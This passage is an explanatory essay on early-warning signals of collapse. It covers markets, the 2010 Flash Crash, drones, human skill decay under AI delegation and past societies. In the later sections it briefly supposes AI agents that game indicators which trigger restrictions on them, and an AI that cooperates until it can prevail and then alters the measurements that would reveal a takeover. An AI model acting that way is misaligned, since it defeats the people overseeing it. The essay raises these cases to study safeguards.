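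High-frequency traders, whose programs hold a position only briefly, bought some of the contracts and began selling them to one another. At one stage they traded 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The seller's quota was 9% of trading volume, so this trading raised it by about 2,400 contracts, though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts they bought.

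Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the program sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW reports that over the same minutes, all investors reducing their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts, and those adding to theirs bought 50,000. Other traders had to absorb the remaining 30,000, slightly fewer than the program alone had sold.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange, Stop Logic, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the rally happened because the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but SEC slides also show the rebound starting at the pause. The selling program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose, so its orders alone can't explain how far the price had fallen.

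Despite the pause, a second shortage of buyers hit individual shares from about 2:45. Some orders were matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices, such as a penny, that dealers post only because the rules require them to quote a price. In June the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share that moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later said the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

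The Flash Crash was closer to a brief loss of control than to a tipping point in the strict sense, because prices did not settle in a new state. Each program did roughly what its owner had told it to, nobody had planned the combined result, and the fall was over before any committee could have met. The CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* records that the regulators' staff released their final findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. A rule written beforehand interrupted the fall without a human decision. It needed no early-warning signal because it reacted to the price movement itself.

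### VPIN and the argument over it

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that the order flow had given a warning. Dealers who quote prices lose money to traders who know more than they do, and orders that come mostly from one side can be a sign of such traders. If the losses grow, the dealers withdraw and leave few orders for anyone to trade with. The measure is called VPIN, for volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, and takes four steps:

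1. Divide the record into buckets of equal trading volume V, for example a fiftieth of an average day's volume. Buckets fill quickly when trading is heavy.
2. Estimate how much of each bucket was buying and how much selling. In the later version, the share of buying is Φ(price change / its standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rise of one standard deviation counts as 84% buying.
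3. Take the difference between buying and selling in each bucket, ignoring its sign.
4. Add up the differences over the last n buckets, typically 50, and divide by n × V.

In an invented example, the price moves by +1, 0, −0.5 and −1.5 standard deviations over four buckets of 1,000 contracts each. The estimated imbalances are about 682, 0, 382 and 866 contracts, which add up to 1,930. Dividing by the total volume of 4,000 gives a VPIN of 0.48. A reading counts as a warning if it is high compared with that market's past readings.

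Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN for the E-Mini reached a record high before the crash began. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) recalculated it and found that the record high came after the crash. They also found that VPIN was a poor predictor of volatility over short periods, and that what predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical link with the pace of trading.

The link is easy to see if one estimates buying and selling minute by minute. On a quiet day, ten minutes of trading might fill a bucket, and if the price rises in five and falls in five, their imbalances cancel. In frantic trading, a single minute can fill the bucket, and a price move of one standard deviation then gives an imbalance of 68%. VPIN rises even though buyers and sellers may be as balanced as before.

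Easley and colleagues replied that Andersen and Bondarenko had not computed the measure properly. The timing of one peak on one afternoon is limited evidence for settling the dispute, and it depends on details of the calculation. The mechanical objection matters more because it applies every day. If VPIN mostly reflects how busy trading is, a supervisor could watch volume and volatility directly.

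### Newer and faster markets

Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for miniature crashes and spikes, in which the price ticked at least ten times in one direction and moved more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520. Events shorter than about a second were much more common than the frequency of longer ones would suggest, which the researchers took as a sign that trading works differently at speeds too fast for people to take part. For comparison, they noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice a threat to the king. No human could act on a warning during such an event, so any safeguard has to be automatic.

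Cryptocurrency markets have since provided faster and more detailed public data. *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse* (2018) proposed autocorrelation and standard deviation of daily prices as warnings of a collapse. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, tested that kind of claim on seven bitcoin crashes between 2022 and 2025. He studied the market for perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that people often buy largely with borrowed money. When the price falls far enough, the exchange automatically sells a borrower's position, which lowers the price and forces further sales. On 10 October 2025, after the US unexpectedly announced tariffs, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions this way within hours.

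Garcia Seuma computed the indicators for two crashes, using 39 combinations of settings for each variable, and got opposite results. Before the October 2025 crash, autocorrelation rose in the price in only 4 of the 39 combinations, but in the total value of open contracts in 23 and in the balance of buying and selling orders in 29. Before a crash in August 2024, it rose in the price in 28 combinations, in open contracts in 3 and in orders in 1. He says he would have published a "clean, mechanistically plausible, and wrong" claim if he had stopped after analysing the October 2025 crash, which seemed to show that the instability was in the borrowing and was not visible in the price.

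The signal appeared in the price before five of the seven crashes, but not before the two that followed sudden tariff news. Garcia Seuma suggests that slowing down appears when trouble builds over hours or days, but has no time to develop when news arrives within minutes. That fits the theory, but he formed the idea from the same seven crashes, and five out of seven is weak evidence by itself. If prices had a 50% chance of showing the signal with no crash ahead, at least five of seven would show it 23% of the time.

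The variance of the balance between buying and selling orders fell before all six crashes for which he had data, although the textbook signal is a rise. This was the one pattern that held up when he compared crashes with 300 ordinary moments in the market. Two of the six falls were no larger than those at ordinary moments, so he treats the pattern as a fact about crashes in general and doesn't recommend it as an alarm.

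*The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) examines individual traders rather than markets. On Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, people can have their accounts automatically copy a "master" trader, so they would like to know when the master is about to suffer a ruinous loss, or blow-up. The study covered every master trader, and its methods were fixed before the results were seen. Only about 9% of blow-ups followed a visible drift in the trader's behaviour, and the study's own detector gave a warning before 2%. When drift came first, it typically preceded the blow-up by about 13 days, and in 215 of 216 cases it consisted of growing leverage. Looking only at those 216 cases would make drift seem a far more reliable warning than it is.

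These newer tests improve on earlier methods by using comparison periods, untouched cases and rules fixed in advance. Under those conditions, most of the apparent warnings disappear. Neither of the 2026 studies separates AI models from other traders, so the indicators remain untested in a market run mainly by learning systems.

### Traders who can see the warning

Unlike algae before a bloom, traders can respond to a forecast. Diks and colleagues call them "atoms that can think" and suggest that a credible warning of a crash could make them sell and so bring the crash forward. Quax and colleagues also consider the opposite possibility, that central banks or traders may respond to a known indicator until it returns to normal. The system would then avoid the kinds of collapse it has indicators for but stay exposed to others. The university's announcement mentions only the hopeful possibility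 that banks and pension funds would adjust in time.

Reactions to an indicator's warnings distort its record, because a crash that regulators prevent counts as a false alarm and a crash that panic causes counts as a correct warning. For example, an indicator might give ten warnings, six of which would be followed by a crash if nobody reacted. If regulators act on the warnings and prevent four of the crashes, the record will show two correct warnings and eight false alarms. If the warnings instead cause a panic that turns two harmless episodes into crashes, it will show eight correct warnings and two false alarms.

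People may also change their behaviour to avoid triggering an indicator. If regulators halted trading whenever VPIN was high, a large seller would have a reason to break up orders to keep it low. AI agents could do the same with any indicator they can observe that triggers restrictions on them. Regulators have to allow for this from the start when they design a rule that acts on the quantity it measures, such as one that ties banks' capital to credit growth.

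Finance offers little evidence on how large these effects are. Nearly all the studies described here computed their indicators from records of periods when traders were not watching those indicators, so even the good results may not carry over to a published warning. The five-second pause was less exposed to this problem because it applied to every trader at once, whatever they believed. But traders who see the price approaching a known limit may hurry to sell before the halt.

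## Machines held steady by a controller

Machines allow a cleaner test of early-warning signals than markets or lakes do. Engineers can damage a drone by a measured amount, fly it many times and compare the results with undamaged flights, and the drone's flight software doesn't react to a published warning, as traders may. But a controller is designed to keep a machine's behaviour normal, and can go on doing so while the machine gets closer to failure.

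### How control hides a weakness

A feedback controller measures a system's output, compares it with a target and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the target is 20 °C. The heater can deliver at most 10 kW, and the house loses 0.2 kW for each degree of difference between inside and outside, so the heater runs at 4 kW. If the insulation decays until the house loses 0.4 kW per degree, the heater runs at 8 kW and the room stays at 20 °C. At 0.5 kW per degree, the heater is at full power and the room is still at 20 °C. The room cools only if the insulation decays further. Someone watching the thermometer would see no change until the heater had no spare capacity, but the heating bill would have risen much earlier.

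Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In a passage quoted in a later commentary, *Ironies of automation* (2020), she warns that automatic control can "'camouflage' system failure by controlling against the variable changes". Woods and Branlat use "decompensation" in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* for the stage at which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances accumulate. They illustrate their patterns with firefighting and crisis management.

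The heater fails because it runs out of power. A controller can also fail with power to spare, if its corrections come too late.

### Corrections that arrive late

Someone adjusting a shower with long pipes feels the effect of each turn of the tap only after a delay. Let x be the error in the water temperature, g the share of the perceived error that the person corrects at each step, and d the delay in steps. Then

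x next = x now − g × (x as it was d steps ago)

Suppose the water suddenly becomes 10 degrees too hot and g is 0.8. Without a delay, the error in degrees goes 10, 2, 0.4 and soon becomes negligible. With a delay of two steps, it goes 10, 10, 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, and four steps later the water is more than 21 degrees too hot. Each correction responds to an error that has already changed, so the swings grow without further disturbance. If the person corrects half as strongly, the swings die out.

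The error dies out only if g is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one step, and below about 0.62 with a delay of two. A rule that has worked for years can therefore become unstable if something in the loop slows down, even if nobody has changed the rule.

Recovery also slows near these limits. With a delay of one step, the swings shrink to 71% of their size at each step when g is 0.5, and to 95% when g is 0.9. When g is 1, they don't shrink at all. But the lag-1 autocorrelation under random shocks is 1/(1 + g), which falls from 0.67 to 0.53 as g rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This happens because the temperature swings from hot to cold and back about every six steps, so neighbouring readings differ considerably. An analyst has to take many readings within each swing to see the usual rise in autocorrelation before this kind of instability.

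Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) give examples closer to real machinery in *Early warning signals for loss of control*. One controller followed its target almost perfectly but became unstable when they added a slow actuator, the part that carries out the controller's commands. In another example, a faster actuator and a resonating sensor were each harmless alone but together made the system unstable. The third was a weight on a spring, which became unstable when the strength of correction passed 4.59. They simulated it at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, and autocorrelation in the weight's motion rose at each step. They took ten readings a second, which was fast enough because each swing lasts about six seconds near the limit.

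### A drone with damaged propellers

*Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the 2025 preprint. It reports the same main figures and adds results for flights in wind. The paper opens with the January 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182. The accident report attributed the crash to a build-up of faults and to control systems that overcompensated and reacted late.

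In experiments, researchers cut pieces off one propeller of a small, self-flying drone with four rotors. With 30% of the blade missing, the drone consistently lost control and shot upwards while its rotor speeds oscillated violently. With 15% missing, it usually flew, but sometimes lost control in demanding manoeuvres. With 10% missing, it followed its path almost exactly as an undamaged drone did, so its flying did not reveal the weakness.

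The researchers collected 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 with no damage, 105 with 10% and 92 with 15%. The drone hovered, flew in circles or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They counted only flights that ended without a crash. At 15% damage, the drone failed some tasks so often that the researchers could not complete the planned five flights.

The drone study used the speeds of the four rotors, which show what the controller is doing to keep the drone on course. The speeds were recorded 500 times a second. After removing slow trends with a moving average of three readings, the study computed autocorrelation within a window of 300 readings, or 0.6 seconds, that slid along the record. Each flight gave four values, the median autocorrelation for each rotor.

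The comparison between damaged and undamaged flights uses the probability of superiority, another name for the AUC described earlier. Here it is the probability that a random value from the damaged flights is higher than a random value from the undamaged flights, with ties counting as half.

| Damage | Probability of superiority (95% interval) | Typical rise in autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 (0.54–0.63) | 0.006 |
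| 15% | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) | 0.027 |

At 10% damage, the signal is real but too weak to judge a single flight by. At 15%, it would rank a damaged and an undamaged reading correctly about three times out of four, but at that level the drone was already losing control occasionally. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats the four rotors of one flight as independent although they share a frame and a controller. Unlike many of the lake and market results, this one holds up well when the settings change. It remained largely significant across a wide range of windows, though it weakened as the autocorrelation window grew longer.

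Wind also raised autocorrelation, which made 10% damage hard to distinguish from a gust. Damage of 15% still showed through.

The researchers then flew a similar drone with different software, Betaflight, under a human pilot. This drone could hover with 55% of a blade missing, and its autocorrelation also rose with damage over 120 flights. The researchers attribute its greater tolerance mainly to the software, which relies less on the accelerometers that a damaged propeller shakes. That is plausible, since the first drone couldn't hover at 30% damage even under manual control. But the second drone was also much lighter, at 283 grams compared with 494, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software. It does show that how much damage a machine can tolerate depends on its controller as well as its hardware.

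Van Beers and colleagues describe several limits of the indicator. It needs a baseline from a healthy system, and if that system was already close to instability, the system may fail before the readings change much. The indicator doesn't measure how far away the threshold is. It also doesn't identify the cause of the instability, so it gives little guidance on what to repair. It depends on measuring an informative variable often and accurately enough. They recommend using whatever the controller sends to the machine, but say that finding such a variable remains an open problem for many real systems. They computed the indicator from recorded flights and have not yet tested it as a live alarm.

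### The controller's effort

A simulation in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why it helps to watch the controller. A computer balanced a pole on a moving cart while the researchers strengthened the force that tips the pole over. They ran 100 simulations at each strength and measured autocorrelation in the force the actuator applied to the cart.

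| Tipping force (normal = 1) | Average error in the pole's angle (radians) | Median autocorrelation of the applied force | Poles that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.544 | – | 98% |

The pole stood as straight at twice the normal force as it did at half, but the pattern of the controller's effort had changed.

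The table compares the autocorrelation of the effort with the average size of the error. It doesn't include the autocorrelation of the error, which might have risen too, as it did for the weight on a spring. So the evidence supports measuring the controller's effort when the output looks normal on average, but it doesn't show that effort is always a better variable to measure than error.

Autocorrelation also depends on how hard the machine is working. In real flights with about 14.5% of one rotor's thrust missing, it showed no apparent change while the drone hovered. It rose only when the drone flew a figure of eight, which the drone still did well. At 21.5%, autocorrelation was higher even during hovering, and all five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash or involved uncontrolled climbs. Van Beers and colleagues conclude that easy operation can reveal whether harder operation would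 be dangerous. Their simulated hovering flights support this, but the real hovering flights at 14.5% count against it.

In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026) try to turn the signal into an alarm. They analysed 91 real losses of control on four drones, most of them caused by a fast spin in which the motors responded too late. Their detector caught 90. In the other flight, it raised an alarm before the dangerous manoeuvre began, which they count as a false alarm. It also gave false alarms in 5 of 31 ordinary flights. This is a better record than the signals have in lakes or markets, and including ordinary flights makes it a fair test of false alarms.

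The forecasts gave at most 0.9 seconds' notice, which may be enough for software that updates thousands of times a second, but hardly for a person. The detector identified all eight uncontrolled climbs on two drones that were not used to design it, but its timing forecasts were off by an average of about 3.1 seconds for one drone and 0.7 seconds for the other. As with sudden shocks to a lake or forest, none of these methods can be expected to warn of a collision or a sudden complete fault.

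### When the controller is a person

People who oversee AI systems are also controllers, because they notice errors and correct them to try to keep the results acceptable. So it makes sense to record how much correcting they have to do, as well as how good the results look. The drone studies give much less reason to expect that autocorrelation in those corrections would reveal a loss of control. They tested no human overseers of AI, and inferring stability from effort depends on the flight software following the same rule throughout. Under a fixed rule, a new pattern in the rotor speeds means that something about the drone or its surroundings has changed, but a new pattern in a person's corrections could also mean that the person has started correcting errors differently.

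The hypothetical insurer's AI agents make 100 errors a week, and human reviewers find and correct 80. Later the agents make 160 errors a week, and the reviewers, now tired, find only half. They still correct 80 a week, so a record of their corrections shows no change, even though the errors they miss have risen from 20 to 80.

People doing this kind of work are likely to tire. In *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can watch a source of information for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. The more reliable the agents are, the less there is to see. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but asks who will notice when the alarm fails. A review published three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described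 remained. Tired people also respond later, and in the shower example a longer delay alone made a safe strength of correction unsafe.

People under strain do resemble the drone's controller in one respect. According to 1cademy's summary of the compensatory control model from psychology, they protect their main task by drawing on a limited reserve of effort, and less important tasks can suffer unnoticed. For example, a reviewer might keep up with the claims but stop writing notes on why the agents went wrong.

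Learning makes effort harder to interpret. Practised reviewers can correct the same errors in half the time, so a fall in hours may mean that they have improved or that they have stopped looking closely. Learning can also increase the margin of safety, which a fixed flight controller can't do for itself. But it can leave people relying on habits that no longer fit, and Woods and Branlat list getting stuck in outdated behaviours as another basic way adaptive systems fail.

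If the reviewers hand their checks to a second AI system, the signal can disappear, because their own hours drop to almost nothing while the results stay good. The second system's corrections could be measured, much like the rotor speeds, and might show whether the two systems keep each other stable, but they would not show whether anyone at the insurer could still step in.

People can also change the target. When the house in the earlier example loses 0.6 kW per degree, the heater can't hold 20 °C even at full power. If someone lowers the thermostat to 16 °C, the heater needs to supply only 9.6 kW, so the system seems to have recovered some reserve. An insurer that comes to accept errors in 5% of claims instead of 2% will also have less to correct. Unless somebody has kept a record of the old standard, the reviewers' lighter workload will look like an improvement.

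The data would also be scarce. The drone produced 300 readings in 0.6 seconds, but an organisation that recorded its corrections once a week would need almost six years to collect 300. The researchers could also compare their readings with 50 flights of an undamaged drone. A firm that starts counting corrections after it has handed most of its work to AI has no record of a healthy period to compare with.

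## Whether human control would be lost through a tipping point

While a person corrects a team of AI agents, the organisation around that person lets staff go, stops teaching the manual procedure and competes with firms that have delegated more. Human control has a tipping point only if changes like these reinforce one another strongly enough. In that case, control could collapse suddenly, and recovery from small disturbances might slow beforehand. Otherwise, control could still decline until none was left, with or without the usual early-warning signals.

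### Feedbacks that could create a threshold

People who delegate a task practise it less and get worse at it, which gives them more reason to delegate. As fewer people do the work by hand, their employer has less reason to pay instructors, update the manual or take on trainees, so returning to manual work becomes more expensive. Firms that stop paying people to stay in charge can undercut those that still do. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a state that gets its work and revenue from machines needs its citizens less, which leaves citizens with less power to resist further automation.

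None of these loops has to produce a threshold. Abrams and colleagues point out that a weak reinforcing feedback settles after a finite change. Suppose ten insurers dismiss their human reviewers, and every ten dismissals lead five more insurers to follow. The loop gain is 0.5, and the change stops after about 20 insurers (10 + 5 + 2.5 + ...). With a gain of 0.9, it stops after about 100, and with a gain above 1, it continues until every insurer has followed.

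The gains of feedback loops that affect the same decision roughly add up. Four loops with a gain of 0.3 each would have a combined gain of 1.2, enough for a change to keep growing, although none of them could sustain that growth alone. Stabilising loops, such as customers paying extra for a human decision, reduce the total. A researcher who studies one loop at a time could therefore miss a threshold, but finding many loops doesn't prove that a threshold exists.

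Most of the data concern individual skill. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several examples. Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower than others on exams without it, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no such drop. After 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy, experienced endoscopists found 21% fewer precancerous growths when the AI was removed. These results show that skills can decay quickly and that how people use the tool matters. They don't show whether the decay leads people to delegate more, which is the other half of the loop.

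A similar loop may affect knowledge that many people share. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) evaluates a model in which a physician who works through a hard case helps the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. AI can replace the physician's help without adding to this shared knowledge. The shared knowledge then shrinks, and in time the AI's advice gets worse because it draws on that knowledge. In the model, this ends in collapse only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. If curiosity or professional pride keeps them working on hard cases, shared knowledge may shrink without collapsing.

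The feedback loop between states and citizens is the hardest to measure. Public accounts would show a fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, but they would not show how much influence citizens had lost as a result.

### Two models of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues turn the skill loop into two equations. H is human skill, D is the share of tasks people delegate, and K is the AI's skill, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

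dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People learn from the tasks they still do, at a rate set by α, and forget in proportion to what they delegate, at a rate set by β. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). This peer pressure is the model's closest equivalent to competition between firms. The parameter ε, normally 0.01, lets people relearn a skill they have entirely lost, and Park and colleagues interpret it as the training programmes, documents and apprenticeships that an institution keeps.

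While K is below 1, the equations have two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. The skilled state becomes unstable only when K reaches 1, but in simulations of 100 people with random variation, average skill fell well before that. It stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. Park and colleagues explain that random shocks push individuals over the boundary between the two states before the skilled state disappears.

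They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold. Their largest test fits the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It uses internet adoption to represent delegation, so it provides little evidence about AI. It also takes delegation as given instead of letting it respond to skill. Under that assumption, the first equation has only one stable level of skill, so even a perfect fit wouldn't be evidence that two stable levels exist.

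Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove a similar result for their own model. If somebody fixes the share p of tasks delegated, skill settles at

skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ = 2, skill settles at 0.82 when people delegate a tenth of their tasks and at 0.33 when they delegate half. It declines smoothly, without a threshold. But if people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, the model has two stable states and a boundary between them. Someone exactly as skilled as the AI ends up fully dependent if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks when the AI's skill is 0.5, or more than a ninth when it is 0.8.

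In this model, delegation can improve results at first and worsen them later, and a better AI can greatly lengthen the period in which delegation seems to help. An employer who tracked only the quality of the work might therefore see nothing wrong until workers had lost most of their skill. Huang and Vishnoi found the same two states in several variants, including one in which people learn from the AI's answers. They did not calibrate the model to human behaviour, so it can't show how close anyone is to the boundary.

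Park and colleagues suggest watching measurements of skill for critical slowing down, but their equations imply that delegation would be a better measure to watch. Near the skilled state, a temporary rise in delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K), which falls to zero as AI catches up with people. A dip in skill alone recovers at a rate of about α however good the AI is. The same is true of Huang and Vishnoi's model, where delegation fades 96% more slowly when the AI's skill is 0.9 than when it is 0.5. Skill scores would show the slowing if shocks changed how much people delegate, because skill then follows, but not if shocks affected only skill. The predator's numbers similarly failed to show the slowing in the silent collapses described earlier.

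Park and colleagues also claim that lost skill is almost impossible to regain, because recovery takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. This looks overstated, because if everyone stops delegating, skill in their first equation grows exponentially from its low starting point and reaches half its maximum after about 4.6/α. Their own sensitivity test supports this, since cutting ε from 0.25 to 0.01 made recovery take 2.8 times as long, whereas their formula implies 25 times. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating as long as the AI is better than they are.

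In Park and colleagues' simulations, regular practice raises skill, but by less than their summary suggests. At K = 0.9, doing a fifth of tasks without AI raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still well below the 0.5 they treat as resilient. Reaching 0.5 required doing 40% of tasks without AI.

### A borrowed illustration

These models cover a person's skill at a task, which is only part of human control. The grazing model used earlier to test the signals can serve as a picture of the whole. What follows is an illustration only, since nobody has fitted this equation to human control. Let h be people's capacity to steer an AI-run organisation, on a scale from 0 to 10, and c the pressure to delegate:

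dh/dt = h(1 − h/10) − c h²/(h² + 1)

The first term is renewal. Capable people train others, so capacity grows by itself until it nears 10. The second term is loss, which is close to c whenever h is well above 1. In a pasture, h is the vegetation, and a herd eats about the same amount whether the grass is thick or just adequate. Renewal is fastest at h = 5, where it replaces 2.5 units of capacity per unit of time, so capacity falls whenever the pressure removes more than that.

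Capacity drifts down to 4.8 as the pressure c rises to about 2.6, then collapses to about 0.4. To restore it, people have to reduce the pressure below about 1.8.

If the loss term is instead c h, the pressure removes a fixed share of whatever capacity is left. Capacity settles at 10(1 − c), which declines smoothly to zero as c rises to 1. The recovery rate is 1 − c, so it also falls to zero. The table compares the two versions at equal recovery rates and gives the autocorrelation of measurements taken once per unit of time.

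| Recovery rate | Lag-1 autocorrelation | With a threshold | Without a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.46 | c = 1, h = 8.9 | c = 0.22, h = 7.8 |
| 0.47 | 0.62 | c = 2, h = 7.3 | c = 0.53, h = 4.7 |
| 0.19 | 0.83 | c = 2.5, h = 5.8 | c = 0.81, h = 1.9 |

Someone who saw only the autocorrelation rise from 0.46 to 0.83 could not tell which version applied. In the version with a threshold, a little more pressure would destroy most of the remaining capacity, whereas in the other, most of the capacity has already gone and the rest will decline gradually.

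Measuring capacity would help to distinguish a system with a threshold from one without. By the time the recovery rate has fallen by three quarters, capacity has fallen by about a third with a threshold and by three quarters without one. But this comparison requires a measure of capacity with a true zero, and some reason to think that one of these two equations is right.

The two versions differ in whether the pressure eases as capacity shrinks. An insurer resembles the version with a threshold if it closes 20 claims posts every year, however many are left, and the version without one if it closes a tenth of the remaining posts each year. Personnel records could show which pattern a firm follows, though posts are only one part of capacity.

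A smooth decline can still be hard to reverse. In the version without a threshold, suppose capacity has fallen to 0.01 and people then cut the pressure to 0.5. Capacity starts to grow at once, but takes about 12 units of time to reach 2.5, half its new resting level. If a unit is a year, the organisation spends more than a decade with little control, even though it never crossed a tipping point.

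### Drift, speed and sudden takeover

Several writers doubt that there is a threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes using public information to detect loss of control over AI, says that such loss is "not a single threshold event" and is often gradual. It predicts that the loss will come mostly from institutions, old computer systems and the pressures of daily work. If this is right, an organisation would do better to track its remaining capacity for control than to look for signs of an approaching collapse.

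A drift may not produce even the slowing shown in the smooth version above. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with fixed delegation, if an employer with Δ = 2 raises the share of delegated tasks year by year from 10% to 50%, skill falls from 0.82 to 0.33, but its recovery rate doubles, from 0.16 to 0.33. Autocorrelation would fall while people lost most of their skill, so an analyst watching for it to rise would miss the decline. This result depends partly on the mathematical form that keeps skill between 0 and 1, which Huang and Vishnoi chose for convenience, so real skills may behave differently.

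A different objection is that, even if a threshold exists, AI's abilities may cross it too fast for warning signals to develop. Park and colleagues hold AI's ability, K, constant, but acknowledge that in reality it rises, perhaps faster than societies can adapt. They estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional benchmarks by expert scores, which gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4. By this measure, AI went from well below their threshold to just above it in one generation of models. As Park and colleagues say, the benchmarks probably overstate what the models could do at work, but the example shows how much K can rise in a single step.

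In the grazing illustration, suppose the pressure jumps from 1 to 3. As with the lake whose sewage works failed, the earlier measurements contain no warning. After the jump, capacity takes about 11 units of time to fall from 8.9 to 2. Capacity recovers if people reduce the pressure to 2 within that time, but settles at 0.7 if they do so later. Anyone measuring capacity itself could still see the fall in time to act.

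An abrupt takeover, as under Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis, might leave no such interval. An AI system that cooperates until it can prevail would leave an ordinary record of errors, corrections and recoveries up to that point. People might still control routine work as well as ever the day before. A concealed takeover would be even harder to detect, because the system could also alter the measurements. *Signals in the Noise* acknowledges that its proposal can't by itself detect a catastrophic loss of control in real time, partly because the most useful evidence is not public.

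Flat indicators are therefore no evidence against a takeover. People would have to guard against one in other ways, such as testing the systems directly and limiting what they can reach. The indicators could still be useful for slower processes. Several of these processes may also occur together. Skills could decline gradually across an industry while competition pushes one firm after another over a threshold, and both would leave people less able to resist a takeover.

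### Warning signals in past societies

Nobody can yet test these accounts on a society run by AI, but archaeologists have looked for early-warning signals before past social upheavals. Downey, Haas and Shennan studied farming populations in Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. They found that in seven of nine regions, autocorrelation and variance both rose before the population collapsed, according to a news report that reprints their abstract (*Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse*, 2016).

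If the two indicators always moved together and each region had an even chance of success, seven or more successes in nine would occur 9% of the time. If the indicators moved independently, the figure would be about 0.1%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, so the result is suggestive. But Downey and colleagues had to estimate population by adding up the probability distributions of radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. A single date can be uncertain by decades or more, which smooths the estimated population curve, and a small number of dates can make the curve rise and fall by chance. They concluded from simulations that such effects were unlikely to explain the pattern.

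*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used better data. Tree rings in old beams from the south-western United States show the exact year people felled each tree. This gave a yearly record of building activity over eight centuries, during which the Pueblo societies went through five transformations in settlement, architecture and pottery. Building activity was high between the transformations and fell sharply around each one.

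Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five transformations. Scheffer and colleagues compared the rises in autocorrelation with randomised series and estimated a combined probability of 0.0038 for such rises occurring by chance. The result held for a wide range of window lengths and smoothing widths. Poor harvests don't explain the transformations well, because equally bad years had often passed without one. Scheffer and colleagues think people were losing faith in the established order as inequality, violence and food shortages grew, so unrest lasted longer after each bad year.

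Autocorrelation and variance could also have risen simply because people were building more. Construction was growing in the periods they examined, and small counts are noisier relative to their size than large ones. Suppose the true rate of felling has a steady autocorrelation of 0.6 and typically strays about 30% from its trend. If archaeologists have 10 dated trees a year, luck in which trees survive lowers the measured autocorrelation to about 0.3. With 50 trees a year, it is about 0.5. The variance of the counts also rises as the number of trees grows. As with persistent weather, a comparison with randomised series can't rule this explanation out.

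Warning signals preceded four reorganisations, but there was no clear signal before the last and most drastic transformation, when the entire farming population left the region in the late 1200s. Scheffer and colleagues attribute this departure to outside forces, including a severe change in climate. The record was also short, so the indicators may have been too noisy to show a signal.

Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, compared two neighbouring areas. Around Mesa Verde, violence increased and more than 20,000 people emigrated by about 1300. Around Zuni, people moved from scattered small buildings into large planned towns within a generation, with no sign of violence. They had expected settlement sizes to vary less before the peaceful change, but the variation grew in both places.

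The two cases did differ in their institutions. Before the departure from Mesa Verde, public buildings became more varied in size, which Spielmann and colleagues interpret as a sign of competing religious and political groups. This didn't happen at Zuni, where they think stable institutions managed the change. With only two cases, the difference could be a coincidence, but it suggests that variation in what people do may signal a coming change, and that the condition of their institutions shows whether they can steer it.

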